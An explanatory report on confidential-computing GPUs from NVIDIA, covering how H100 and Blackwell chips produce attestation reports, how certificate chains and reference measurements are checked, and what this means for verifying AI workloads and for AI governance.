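# Attested GPUs in the Cloud: The First Deployments and What They Show for AI Governance

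## What is a confidential GPU, and why would anyone need proof of one?

A confidential GPU is a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most of the computing in modern AI, with a mode that hides the code and data on it from whoever runs the surrounding machine. The first on the market was the H100, a data-center chip for which NVIDIA released this mode in 2023. In this mode, the GPU can also sign a report identifying the chip and its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), so a remote customer can check the GPU before sending anything. This kind of proof is called attestation.

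Suppose a hospital wants to run a diagnostic model on its patients' scans and has to rent GPUs from a cloud provider. It can encrypt the scans on disk and in transit across the network, but an ordinary processor can only compute on them once they are decrypted. While they are unencrypted, an administrator of the host machine, or an intruder with the same powers, could copy them from memory. In *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, NVIDIA's white paper for the early release, Nertney (2023) describes data in use as the gap that earlier protections left open.

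Bryan Williams, director of research at University College London Hospitals, said worries about patient privacy were a major obstacle to testing AI algorithms with outside partners. His remark appeared in Microsoft's product announcement, *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI* (2022), where it also helped promote the product. The same announcement mentions banks that cannot work together to detect fraud because they worry about exposing transaction data.

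A company that has trained a model faces a similar problem. It wants to keep secret the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. If the company runs the model on a rented GPU, the operator (whoever runs the data center and physically controls the machines) could in principle copy the weights.

### Where the CPU's protection ends

Cloud providers rent out virtual machines. A program called the hypervisor divides one physical computer among several customers, giving each what looks like a separate computer. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages.

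A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes that power away. It is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its owner's software. Intel's SGX, an early version, shields a portion of a single application. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX shield a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis from IBM Research and Ohio State University, explains that each confidential VM gets its own temporary encryption key. Circuitry in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data on the way to the VM's private memory and decrypts it on the way back, while other checks in the CPU guard against outside interference. The customer no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the cloud's administrators, but must still trust the CPU maker and all the software inside the VM.

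This protection covers only the CPU and the private memory it encrypts. Disks and network cards normally fetch data directly from memory without involving the CPU, but the CPU blocks them from a confidential VM's private pages. The VM therefore usually encrypts the data in software and leaves the ciphertext in an unprotected buffer, where the device picks it up. This works for disks and network cards because they only have to store or carry the data, which they can do without decrypting it.

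To multiply the scans by the weights, a GPU must hold both unencrypted in its own memory, and on an ordinary GPU the host can get at that memory. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), an early design for a GPU with a TEE, explains how. The device driver, the software through which a computer controls the GPU, has complete control over the GPU's memory. An attacker who controls the host's software can therefore read that memory directly or map a victim's memory into the attacker's own channel. A hospital with a confidential VM and an ordinary GPU had to choose between computing slowly on the CPU and putting its data on a GPU whose memory the host could read.

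Volos and colleagues argued that encrypting a GPU's memory, as CPUs do, would take up memory capacity and bandwidth, which GPUs are always short of, because it requires an encryption engine and a tree of hashes to detect tampering. They also noticed that a GPU needs this protection less. A CPU's memory sits on separate modules, and a probe can fairly easily pick up data from the copper traces that connect them to the CPU. In server GPUs, the memory chips sit inside the same package as the processor, joined to it through a thin layer of silicon that is very hard to reach. The data could therefore stay unencrypted inside the package, provided that the hardware kept the host out and encrypted whatever crossed the PCIe bus, which connects the CPU and GPU.

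The H100 works in much the same way. The confidential VM encrypts the data and puts it in a shared staging area called the bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data in, decrypts it inside the package and computes on it. It then encrypts the results before they leave the chip and sends them back through the same buffer.

All of this assumes that the VM is talking to the right GPU. In a post on the research behind its confidential GPUs, Microsoft wrote that a hostile host could assign the VM a GPU with the wrong configuration, with outdated or malicious firmware, or with no confidential mode at all. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because an encrypted channel to an impostor still delivers the scans to the attacker. The hospital needs evidence about the GPU itself, but that evidence can only reach it through the host it distrusts.

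### How attestation works

The standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. The attesting device produces evidence about itself, which for a GPU is the attestation report. The verifier checks that evidence and issues a result, and the relying party acts on the result. In the hospital's case, the GPU is the attesting device, and the relying party could be a server that holds the key to the encrypted scans and releases it only if the result is good. The verifier could be an online service or a program the hospital runs itself, since one party may fill several roles.

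Birkholz and colleagues compare one arrangement to a passport. A citizen shows a birth certificate to the passport office (the verifier) and afterwards shows only the passport at the border (the relying party), so the border officer does not need to know what a genuine birth certificate looks like. The other common arrangement resembles an employer's background check. The relying party receives the raw evidence and sends it to a verifier to assess.

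Four cryptographic ingredients make the evidence worth having.

**Measurement.** A measurement is a hash of firmware, software or configuration that a device records as it starts. A hash is a short number computed from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. In a typical boot sequence, code in read-only memory measures the next program before launching it, that program measures the one after it, and so on, so no program has to measure itself. The verifier compares the measurements with the expected values, called reference values, which usually come from the manufacturer.

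**Signature.** The operator's machine carries the report to the verifier and could alter it on the way, so the device signs the report with a private key that stays inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. If the operator changes even one measurement, the check fails.

**Certificate chain.** A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the report, so the verifier also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. For the H100, the chain starts with NVIDIA's root authority and runs through intermediate certificates to a key unique to the individual GPU, which certifies the key that signed the report. The verifier needs to know only the root public key in advance. It must also check whether NVIDIA has revoked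 any certificate in the chain, because otherwise a stolen key would still be accepted.

An operator could save a genuine report from a healthy GPU, install bad firmware, and hand over the old report. To prevent this, whoever wants the proof first sends a **nonce**, a fresh random number (at least 128 bits long in the procedure Nertney describes), which the device must include in what it signs. A report with the right nonce cannot be older than the nonce, but its measurements can be, because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the device may have taken them at startup, long before it signed them.

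If all the checks pass, the server releases the key, and the hospital's VM can decrypt the scans and send them to the GPU. If any check fails, the server keeps the key and the operator has only the encrypted scans. Birkholz and colleagues describe almost the same procedure for a model developer, in which a service releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, only after a protected environment on the device passes its checks.

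The hospital no longer depends on the cloud provider's word, but it does depend on NVIDIA, whose certificates anchor the chain, and on the factory process that puts the keys into the chips. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises that process can forge evidence. A matching measurement shows only that the firmware is what NVIDIA published, and that firmware can still contain bugs.

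### From research designs to the H100

Two Microsoft researchers and a colleague in Lisbon designed Graviton to stop the driver from managing GPU memory directly. The driver instead had to send its requests to the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the host. The command processor tracked who owned which memory and rejected requests that would expose one customer's data to anyone else. The GPU could also produce measurements that a remote party could verify. No such chip existed, so Volos and colleagues emulated the new hardware on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. On machine-learning benchmarks they measured an overhead of 17 to 33 percent, mostly from encrypting and decrypting traffic. This was decent evidence that the slowdown would be tolerable, but the emulation could not show how well a real chip would resist attack.

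*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019), a paper from KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University, addressed the same gap with a design called HIX. HIX changed the path between the CPU and the GPU but not the GPU itself. According to Gu and colleagues, this left it with no defense against hardware attacks on the PCIe bus or on GPU memory. Other groups later tried to close the gap in software, for instance by analyzing GPU programs before loading them. The most direct solution required altering a commercial GPU, which only a manufacturer could do.

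NVIDIA had already been adding some of the parts over successive products. According to Nertney, the V100 authenticated its firmware, the T4 encrypted it, and the Ampere generation added an external microcontroller that checked whether the firmware was still valid. In March 2022 Microsoft invited customers to a private preview of Azure machines with up to four A100s, the data-center GPU of the Ampere generation, using a feature called Ampere Protected Memory. The GPU set aside a region of its memory that the host and neighboring GPUs could not read. A small security processor on the chip decrypted incoming data and could sign attestation reports. This was a partial solution, since it kept data secret but not code, and it protected neither against tampering.

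The H100 was meant to do both. Nertney's white paper, dated 25 July 2023, set three goals: the host should be unable to read the customer's code and data, it should be unable to alter them, and probes on the PCIe bus or the computer's main memory should reveal nothing. The GPU needed a CPU with a TEE for virtual machines, such as SEV-SNP or TDX, to protect the other end of the connection. The white paper carried a disclaimer that early releases might not support all of its claims, and NVIDIA recommended using them only with representative data and code. NVIDIA later declared the feature generally available for a single GPU attached to a single VM. Gu and colleagues call it the first commercial solution of its kind.

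### Who counts as an attacker

A threat model describes the attackers a design is supposed to stop. NVIDIA's builds on the one for confidential VMs from Intel and AMD, and in effect treats the cloud operator as a potential attacker. In Gu and colleagues' account, the attacker may control the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and may read the computer's main memory. The attacker may also record and alter the traffic between CPU and GPU, install different firmware on the GPU, move the GPU from one VM to another, or pull it out of its slot.

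Nertney's list of threats within scope includes software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the cryptography, rollback and replay. In rollback, the attacker restores an outdated version of the software, while in replay, the attacker records a valid message and sends it again later. To prevent replay, both ends of the encrypted channel keep a running count that changes how each message is encrypted, so a recorded message no longer decrypts when it is sent again.

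The design does not protect against denial of service. The operator can cut the power, disconnect the GPU or take the VM off the network, and no chip can prevent that. But the operator learns nothing from the hospital's work by stopping it, because the hypervisor cannot reach the encryption keys, and they disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

"Sophisticated" physical attacks are also out of scope, and this exclusion matters more. Nertney gives probes on the PCIe bus and on main memory as examples of basic attacks. Gu and colleagues exclude attackers who open the chip package to reach the memory or wiring inside, because dense modern packaging makes such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Volos and colleagues made the same assumption in 2018. They also excluded side channels, which leak secrets through timing or patterns of memory access. NVIDIA's design addresses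 part of that problem by switching off, in full confidential mode, the performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing.

The confidential VM is inside the trusted zone because it holds the data before the GPU does and has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the VM therefore also gets past the GPU's protection. Gu and colleagues cite several published flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX.

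People who want to verify compliance with AI rules took notice because an inspector would be in roughly the same position as the hospital, far from the machine and with no reason to take its owner's word for what it is. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, from the American research institute RAND, already connects attestation with regulatory reporting, though it uses the word in a wider sense that includes a model's fairness and performance.

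## How does an NVIDIA GPU produce an attestation report?

While an H100 starts up, each piece of firmware checks the next, and the hardware records hashes of what it loads. The chip then computes a signing key and opens an encrypted session with the driver in the customer's confidential VM. The VM requests a report by sending a nonce, and the GPU returns the nonce and the recorded hashes under one signature.

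NVIDIA documents only part of this process. Nertney describes the main stages and keys, and NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver and of nvTrust, its set of attestation tools. The GPU's firmware remains closed, and NVIDIA's overviews give little detail about the small processors that run it. To fill the gaps, Gu and colleagues altered the open-source driver to log its exchanges with these processors, intercepted the functions that fetch reports and certificates, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They used a server with eight H100s and attached one of them to a confidential VM. They could observe much of what passed between the driver and the GPU but had to infer what happens inside the chip.

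### The boot sequence

A root of trust is the first component in a chain of checks, so nothing earlier can check it and the customer has to trust it. An NVIDIA engineer gave the boot order in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. On boards with an external root of trust, that component starts first, followed by three small processors inside the H100: the FSP, then the GSP, then SEC2.

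Gu and colleagues identify the external root of trust as the CEC1736, a Microchip controller that sits on the board beside the GPU. It controls the flash memory that stores the board's firmware, and all updates to that memory go through it. When the board powers on, the controller authenticates the FSP's firmware. Over a separate management connection, it can also issue its own report covering itself and the contents of the flash memory.

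The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) first runs instructions from read-only memory inside the GPU, which no update can change, and these authenticate its firmware a second time. The engineer said this double check is why either component could claim to be the root, though he favored the external one because it "comes up first". According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, and by the time the driver loads it has finished booting and can take commands.

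The GSP, or GPU System Processor, handles the GPU's initialization and manages its resources. Its firmware normally ships with the driver, so a driver update can also replace it. The firmware comes in two parts, a small first-stage program called GSP-FMC (for "first mutable code", the first code in the sequence that NVIDIA can change) and a much more general program called the resource manager. Gu and colleagues traced the launch through the driver's code:

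1. The driver unpacks both programs into ordinary, unprotected memory and works out how much GPU memory they will need.
2. It sends the FSP a message with the address of the first-stage program, a SHA-384 hash of it, a signature and the public key for checking that signature.
3. The FSP copies the program into the GPU and verifies the signature. If the signature is good, the program starts.
4. The first-stage program sets aside GPU memory, copies the resource manager into it and verifies that too.
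5. It points the GSP at the resource manager's first instruction, and the GSP begins its normal work.

Both programs pass through memory that a hostile host can read and change. Reading them does no harm, and if the host changes one, it will no longer match its signature. But the public key is in the same message, so the host could try to replace the program, the signature and the key together. The FSP must therefore have an independent way to recognize NVIDIA's key. The kernel documentation does not describe how it does this, although Nertney states that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

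SEC2, the last to start, is a security processor that decrypts and checks data arriving at the GPU and wipes memory that a customer has finished with. According to the forum engineer, the GSP starts it. Gu and colleagues could not confirm how, because the handover happens entirely inside the chip. In the Ampere generation, SEC2 started much earlier in the boot sequence and ran the loader that verified the GSP's firmware, and the driver had to coordinate several stages. For Hopper, the H100's generation, NVIDIA replaced those stages with the single message to the FSP.

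This checking, called secure boot, shows only that NVIDIA signed the firmware. An old version with a known security hole may still have a valid signature. Nertney gives this as the reason for the report, since the customer has to see which versions are running and decide whether to accept them.

So the GPU also keeps a record. The forum engineer describes a separate hardware subsystem, essentially a set of registers, that holds the measurements. Firmware can extend a register but cannot simply overwrite it. In the usual form of this operation, the hardware combines the old value *r* with a new measurement *m* and stores the hash of the two:

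*r*(new) = H(*r*(old) ‖ *m*)

The register's final value depends on everything added to it and the order in which it was added. Malicious firmware that starts late in the sequence can add to the register, but it cannot reproduce the value that a clean start would have left.

### The identity key and the attestation key

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key into each H100's fuses, which are tiny links in the silicon that can be set only once. This device identity key is a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. Nertney writes that NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacture. Customers have to trust NVIDIA on this, because anyone with a copy could forge the chip's signatures.

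The identity key does not sign reports. It signs a certificate for another key, the attestation key, which the GPU computes for itself as it boots. In the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, the GSP begins with its own read-only boot code, then loads and authenticates the first-stage program. The GPU next mixes its fused secret with measurements of particular firmware, and the result determines the attestation key. In outline, if *s* is the fused secret, *m* the firmware measurements and *f* a one-way function, then

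attestation key pair = KeyGen( *f*(*s*, *m*) )

where KeyGen is a fixed procedure that turns a given number into a given key pair. Nothing in the calculation is random. Nertney likewise describes the attestation key as generated "deterministically at each full chip reset". The same chip with the same firmware will always arrive at the same key, so it has no need to store it.

If one bit of the measured firmware changes, *m* changes, so *f* gives an unrelated number and therefore an unrelated key. If an attacker got a modified first-stage program past the signature check, the GPU would measure that program before deriving the key, so the modified program would get a different attestation key from the genuine one. It also could not work out the genuine program's key, as long as it cannot access the fused secret.

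An official update also changes the GPU's attestation key, because the calculation produces a new key whether the change is a repair or an attack. The GPU then needs a new certificate, because the old one will not verify the new reports. A changed key alone is therefore not evidence of tampering.

Gu and colleagues do not list the firmware used to calculate the key, but the order of events suggests that it is the GSP's first-stage program. A change to firmware outside the calculation would not change the key and could show up only in the measurements.

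### Five certificates up to NVIDIA's root

For the H100, Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the chain that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root authority.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The public attestation key. The chip's identity key signs this certificate. |
| Device identity | The GPU | This particular chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's provisioner authority signs it. |
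| Provisioner | The driver | The authority that certifies individual chips |
| Model | The driver | The level between the provisioner and the root |
| Root | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | NVIDIA's root authority, which signs its own certificate |

The chip issues only the attestation certificate. NVIDIA can't prepare this certificate at the factory, because the key it certifies depends on firmware that NVIDIA may not yet have written. The device identity certificate is on the chip from the start. A verifier can also get it from an online NVIDIA service by giving the identifier embedded in the chip, as Nertney describes.

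Three of the five certificates come from the driver, and a compromised driver could supply forgeries. An attacker who created a fake root authority could use it to certify a false model, a false provisioner and a false chip, and every signature in that chain would be valid. The verifier therefore replaces the root certificate it receives with a copy it already holds. A forged chain then fails at the last step, because NVIDIA's real root never signed the certificate below it.

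The identity certificate belongs to one chip for its entire lifetime, so anyone who sees two reports with their certificates can tell whether they came from the same GPU, even if the GPU was moved to another server or its firmware was changed in between.

### The session between driver and GPU

The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard protocol that devices use to identify themselves, report measurements and agree on encryption keys. The driver inside the confidential VM opens the session, and software on the GSP responds.

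The driver and the GPU first agree on a secret that the host, which carries every message between them, cannot learn. Nertney says they use a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In the textbook version, both sides know a public number *g*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ, and the GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*ᵇ. The driver then raises *g*ᵇ to the power *a*, the GPU raises *g*ᵃ to the power *b*, and both get the shared secret *g*ᵃᵇ. The arithmetic takes place in a mathematical group where working backwards from *g*ᵃ to *a* is infeasible. The host sees *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ but cannot compute *g*ᵃᵇ.

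This exchange alone does not protect against a host that sits in the middle and runs one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU. Each side would then share a secret with the host. To rule this out, the driver needs to know that the other party holds an NVIDIA-certified key, so the session has to be tied to the certificates.

The two sides use the shared secret to derive all the keys that protect traffic between them. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys for a single GPU. Six protect the driver's commands to the GSP, small memory transfers and notices of memory faults. Six more protect the channels to SEC2. The H100's eight copy engines, which move bulk data such as model weights, use the other 32. Each engine has four because it needs separate keys for each direction and for ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel.

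Exactly when the session begins is less clear. Gu and colleagues put it before the resource manager's launch in one passage and after it in another.

A GPU in confidential mode allows only one such session between resets, which wipe its memory. This prevents a new driver from starting a session with a GPU that still holds the last customer's data. Normally, the driver shuts a GPU down when no program is using it and sets it up again later. In confidential mode, shutting down would destroy the session keys, and the GPU could not negotiate new ones until it was reset. NVIDIA therefore requires customers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

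### What the report contains

Attestation software in the VM generates a nonce and passes it to the driver, which requests signed measurements from the GSP. The report contains the nonce, 64 measurement records, a block that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, and a signature. The VBIOS is the firmware in the board's flash memory that starts up the graphics card. The identifying block is "opaque", meaning that the SPDM standard leaves its contents to the manufacturer.

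Here is a simplified report. The hashes, nonce and signature are invented and shortened, but the two version numbers come from the machine that Gu and colleagues tested.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 7c41…e09b | Shows that the GPU signed after the request |
| Record 1 | Specification: hash; size: 48 bytes; value: a3f0…51d2 | Measurement of one component or setting |
| Record 2 | Specification: hash; size: 48 bytes; value: 08be…9f37 | Measurement of another |
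| Records 3 to 64 | Same layout | Further measurements |
| Driver version | 550.54.15 | Identifies the driver release |
| VBIOS version | 96.00.61.00.01 | Identifies the VBIOS release |
| Signature | 30f8…c76a | Made with the private attestation key |

The nonce must be the one that the hospital sent. Each record contains a specification of how to read the measurement, the measurement's size, and the measurement itself. In the example, every measurement is a 48-byte SHA-384 hash. Nobody can tell from the hash a3f0…51d2 alone what the component was or whether it was healthy. The hash is useful only when compared with the reference value that NVIDIA publishes for the same record, which the next section covers.

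The verifier uses the version numbers to determine which reference values to fetch. The relying party can use them to spot an outdated release. If the operator has installed a genuine VBIOS from two years ago, the measurements will match the reference values for that release, and only the version number will show that it is out of date. The operator can't hide this by editing the number, because the signature covers it.

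The records cover the GPU's firmware, fuses and configuration, but not the program that the customer is going to run. Measuring every register and every byte of memory would be too much work and would leave NVIDIA with no stable values to publish. The designers therefore chose a limited number of registers whose contents matter for security, including those that show whether the GPU has finished setting itself up for confidential mode.

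The "driver" measurements in the report cover the firmware that NVIDIA's kernel driver loads onto the GPU, according to an explanation in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The driver itself runs on the CPU, and NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". A developer in the thread had loaded a modified kernel driver and expected attestation to fail, but it passed.

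Relying on the GPU's report alone leaves a security gap, because the driver holds the session keys and a tampered driver could leak them. The CPU's attestation has to cover the software inside the VM, including the driver. A later section explains how the two reports fit together.

### Which processor signs?

NVIDIA's own accounts differ on which part of the chip produces the signature. Speakers in a talk at NVIDIA's 2023 developer conference said the FSP handles attestation. NVIDIA's patents assign this job to SEC2, and Gu and colleagues follow the patents in describing SEC2 as the only component with access to the identity key. The engineer in the forum thread on the root of trust instead said that the GSP's software has two separate partitions, one that reads and writes SPDM messages and another that signs them.

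The forum answer fits best with what Gu and colleagues saw from outside, since the driver's SPDM session ends at the GSP and the device identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot code. They don't settle the question, but they suspect that NVIDIA moved the function from one processor to another as its designs evolved. They think the difference doesn't affect security, because all the candidate processors are in the part of the chip that the customer must trust anyway.

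Which processors can reach the signing key matters more to someone auditing the design than to a customer who accepts NVIDIA's firmware as a whole. Each of these processors adds code that could contain a fatal bug, so an auditor who doesn't know which ones they are cannot tell how much code to examine.

### Modes and the ready state

An H100 has three settings for confidential mode. When the mode is off, the GPU behaves like an ordinary one and encrypts nothing. When it is on, all the protections are active, including a firewall that hides the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers from the host. The third setting, DevTools, is for programmers finding out why their code is slow. It keeps the encrypted paths but enables the performance counters that full confidential mode disables.

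The host chooses the setting, although the design treats the host as a possible attacker. Nertney explains that the hypervisor can switch each GPU in a server separately, either over the PCIe bus or through the server's management controller. A switch takes effect only after a reset, during which the GPU locks its memory, erases it along with the registers, and configures the firewall before the next customer gets access. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the setting can have two values at once, an active one for the current session and a stored one that applies from the next boot.

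A dishonest host can leave confidential mode off or choose DevTools, but the customer can detect this through attestation, which the host can't forge. The measurements cover the confidential-mode configuration, and the report shows when DevTools is on.

After a GPU in confidential mode boots, it will not run customer programs until something in the VM puts it in the "ready" state. NVIDIA stresses in its guide to the current attestation software that a successful attestation check does not do this automatically. The user, or the software that manages the user's machines, must set the state, which an administrator of the VM can do with a single command.

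The ready state protects customers from their own mistakes, such as a script that starts loading patient scans before the check has finished. The documents describe no step in which the GPU waits for a verifier's signed approval, so an administrator could skip the check and still set the GPU to ready. An outside party that wanted to keep a GPU idle until it passed inspection would need another mechanism.

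### Reports outside confidential mode

In its first years, attestation was available only as part of confidential computing. In the late 2024 forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a developer asked which GPUs besides the H100 supported it and was told that the Ampere feature had included SPDM as a proof of concept, but "right now it's effectively just Hopper". An earlier version of NVIDIA's instructions for its attestation software also required the user to work inside a confidential VM connected to the GPU.

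NVIDIA's current instructions are broader and list two uses with separate requirements. Attestation for confidential computing still needs a confidential VM with one of two releases of Ubuntu Linux. "General GPU attestation (non-CC)" needs only "a supported NVIDIA GPU" and a software library to collect the evidence, and the ready state doesn't apply. NVIDIA likewise describes its attestation services as a way to check hardware "from a single GPU to a global fleet" in its overview of them.

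NVIDIA's documents establish that a supported GPU can prove its identity and firmware without confidential mode. The guide does not name the supported models, so it leaves open whether an H100 with the mode switched off is one of them. It also does not specify how closely the measurements in a report produced without confidential mode match those from a GPU in that mode.

### What changed with Blackwell

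Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, uses the same attestation procedure for a single GPU, with the same software, verification steps and result format. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* mostly refers readers to the Hopper instructions. Attestation still relies on a private signing key fused into the GPU at manufacture, which NVIDIA describes as never exposed to software, firmware or the host. Blackwell adds encryption on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, so that up to eight can work together in confidential mode.

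According to the Linux kernel documentation, Hopper and Blackwell share one boot sequence, in which the FSP verifies the first-stage program and SEC2 takes no part. However, Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's own driver that lets a Blackwell GPU start the GSP through SEC2 instead, in much the same way. They interpret this as a sign that early security functions are gradually moving into SEC2, though they had no Blackwell GPU to test.

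The larger planned change would remove the bounce buffer from the path between the CPU and the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a design in which the GPU can reach the VM's protected memory directly once the VM has established trust in the GPU, and hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Both the CPU and the GPU must support this, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through.

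This would also change how the VM gets its evidence. In the scheme that Gu and colleagues outline, the host first contacts a security manager inside the GPU over SPDM. A trusted component on the CPU side then checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the confidential VM, which makes the final decision. The scheme was not yet in use when they wrote. Hopper and Blackwell both still sent their data through bounce buffers with release 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in version 6.19, in February 2026.

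## Who checks the report, and against what?

Before the hospital's key server can act on a GPU's report, a verifier has to compare the report's 64 hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. NVIDIA offers two verifiers: a program called the local verifier, which runs inside the customer's confidential VM, and an online service called the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).

### The check, step by step

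Gu and colleagues traced the whole check by intercepting the calls that NVIDIA's open-source verifier makes. With the hospital's key server as the relying party, it runs like this:

1. The key server generates a nonce and sends it to the VM. Software in the VM passes it to the GPU and collects the report and the certificates.
2. The verifier swaps the root certificate it received for its own copy and checks that each certificate carries a valid signature from the authority above it.
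3. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), an internet standard, and gives one of three answers: good, revoked or unknown.
4. It verifies the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate and checks the nonce. It also checks that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.
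5. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads a signed file of reference values for each.
6. It authenticates those files much as it did the GPU, with its own copy of a root certificate, more OCSP requests and a signature check.
7. It compares the measurements in the report with the values that the files allow. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.
8. It issues a result, and the key server decides whether to release the key.

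The revocation check in step 3 is the only way to withdraw trust from a chip. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for two of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, the certificate chain behind the GPU's report does not expire until 31 December 9999. A verifier may also learn of a revocation late, because an OCSP answer stays valid for a set period. The example answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the OCSP service is valid for one day, so a verifier that reuses a stored answer could miss a revocation for that long.

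The certificates for the reference files expire. Those in Intel's sample expire in October and December 2027. After that, a verifier following the same rules would report an expired certificate even if nothing on the GPU had changed, so NVIDIA will have to reissue the files for any release that customers still use.

### What the reference files contain

NVIDIA calls these files reference integrity manifests (RIMs) and generates them when it builds each driver and VBIOS release. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* includes an example for the GB100, a Blackwell chip, with driver 590.16. The example is a text file in a format from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. It starts with the product and version, followed by a numbered list of measurements, NVIDIA's signature, and the certificates for checking that signature.

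Each entry in the list has one or more allowed hashes and a flag showing whether it is active. The two entries printed in the example are inactive and have zeros in place of a hash. The driver and VBIOS files use the same numbering, so the verifier checks that no entry number is active in both. Otherwise, the verifier would have two sets of expected values for the same measurement.

The entries have names, but the names are "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1". In NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the RIM service, the company names six categories of things it measures:

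- static hardware configuration
- firmware and VBIOS
- the state of the hardware as it initializes
- runtime state
- the driver's microcode
- signed opaque data

It gives each category a one-line description and does not connect any of them to record numbers. A customer whose GPU failed on record 17 would know that something was wrong but not what. The first version of NVIDIA's results listed the mismatched records with their expected and actual values, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 omit this list.

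The "driver" reference file covers only the driver's microcode, so a modified kernel driver can pass. The reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* adds that the microcode files are also part of the VM's disk image, and so are "presumably" covered by whatever measures that image. For the kernel driver itself, the developer who started the thread suggested Linux features such as IMA or dm-verity, which check files against known hashes.

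He had also asked whether anyone could reproduce the driver measurements without querying a GPU. The reply didn't answer that, and the thread closed. If outsiders could compute the expected hashes from the published firmware files, they could check NVIDIA's list themselves. For now, they have to rely on NVIDIA's signature.

A 2025 IETF wiki page describes the same service from outside and reports similar gaps for another product, the ConnectX-7 network card. It breaks down the card's reference file and notes that the first measurement was undocumented, although NVIDIA explains the equivalent field for a related card. The page also shows that anyone could list every reference file on the service, including those for network cards and switches.

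### In the customer's VM or at NVIDIA

Both verifiers apply the same reference values. They differ in where the comparison happens and in who vouches for the result.

| | Local verifier | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | Inside the confidential VM | In NVIDIA's cloud |
| NVIDIA services involved | RIM service and OCSP | NRAS, which uses the RIM service and OCSP |
| What the relying party gets | Results from software in the VM | A token with NVIDIA's signature |
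| Whom the relying party must trust | NVIDIA's certificates, reference files and revocation answers, plus the software in the VM | NVIDIA's certificates, reference files and revocation answers, plus NRAS itself |

So the local verifier still needs a network connection. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes it as a balance between local control and cloud support. NVIDIA titles its page on the remote option *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* and discourages running the local verifier on its own in production. Yet the current command-line tool uses the local verifier by default, according to NVIDIA's *Command Reference*.

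Whether NRAS is more secure than a local check depends on who relies on the result. If the VM itself does, NRAS adds little, because an attacker who controls the VM already has the data the check was supposed to protect. The hospital's key server, however, is outside the VM. With a local check, the server receives only the VM's statement that the GPU passed, which a compromised VM could invent, so it would also need the CPU's attestation to show that the VM was running an honest verifier. With NRAS, the server receives a token signed by NVIDIA, and a compromised VM cannot forge that signature.

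As a third option, the hospital could have the key server check the GPU's evidence itself, without relying on the VM's verdict or NRAS. The command-line tool can save the evidence to a file, and the tool on another machine can verify that file if the user supplies the matching nonce.

Anyone who does use NRAS has to trust how NVIDIA runs it. NVIDIA writes in its *Introduction* to the service that it deploys NRAS in an attested enclave, a protected environment much like the customer's own. To rely on that, a customer would have to attest NRAS as well.

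Sites with no outside connection cannot use either verifier in its standard form. For these sites, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, software that keeps a local cache of reference files and OCSP responses. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, the software is available only under an agreement with the company. With the cache, a site doesn't need to contact NVIDIA during each check, but NVIDIA still produces everything in the cache, and a site that rarely refreshes it will be slow to learn of revocations.

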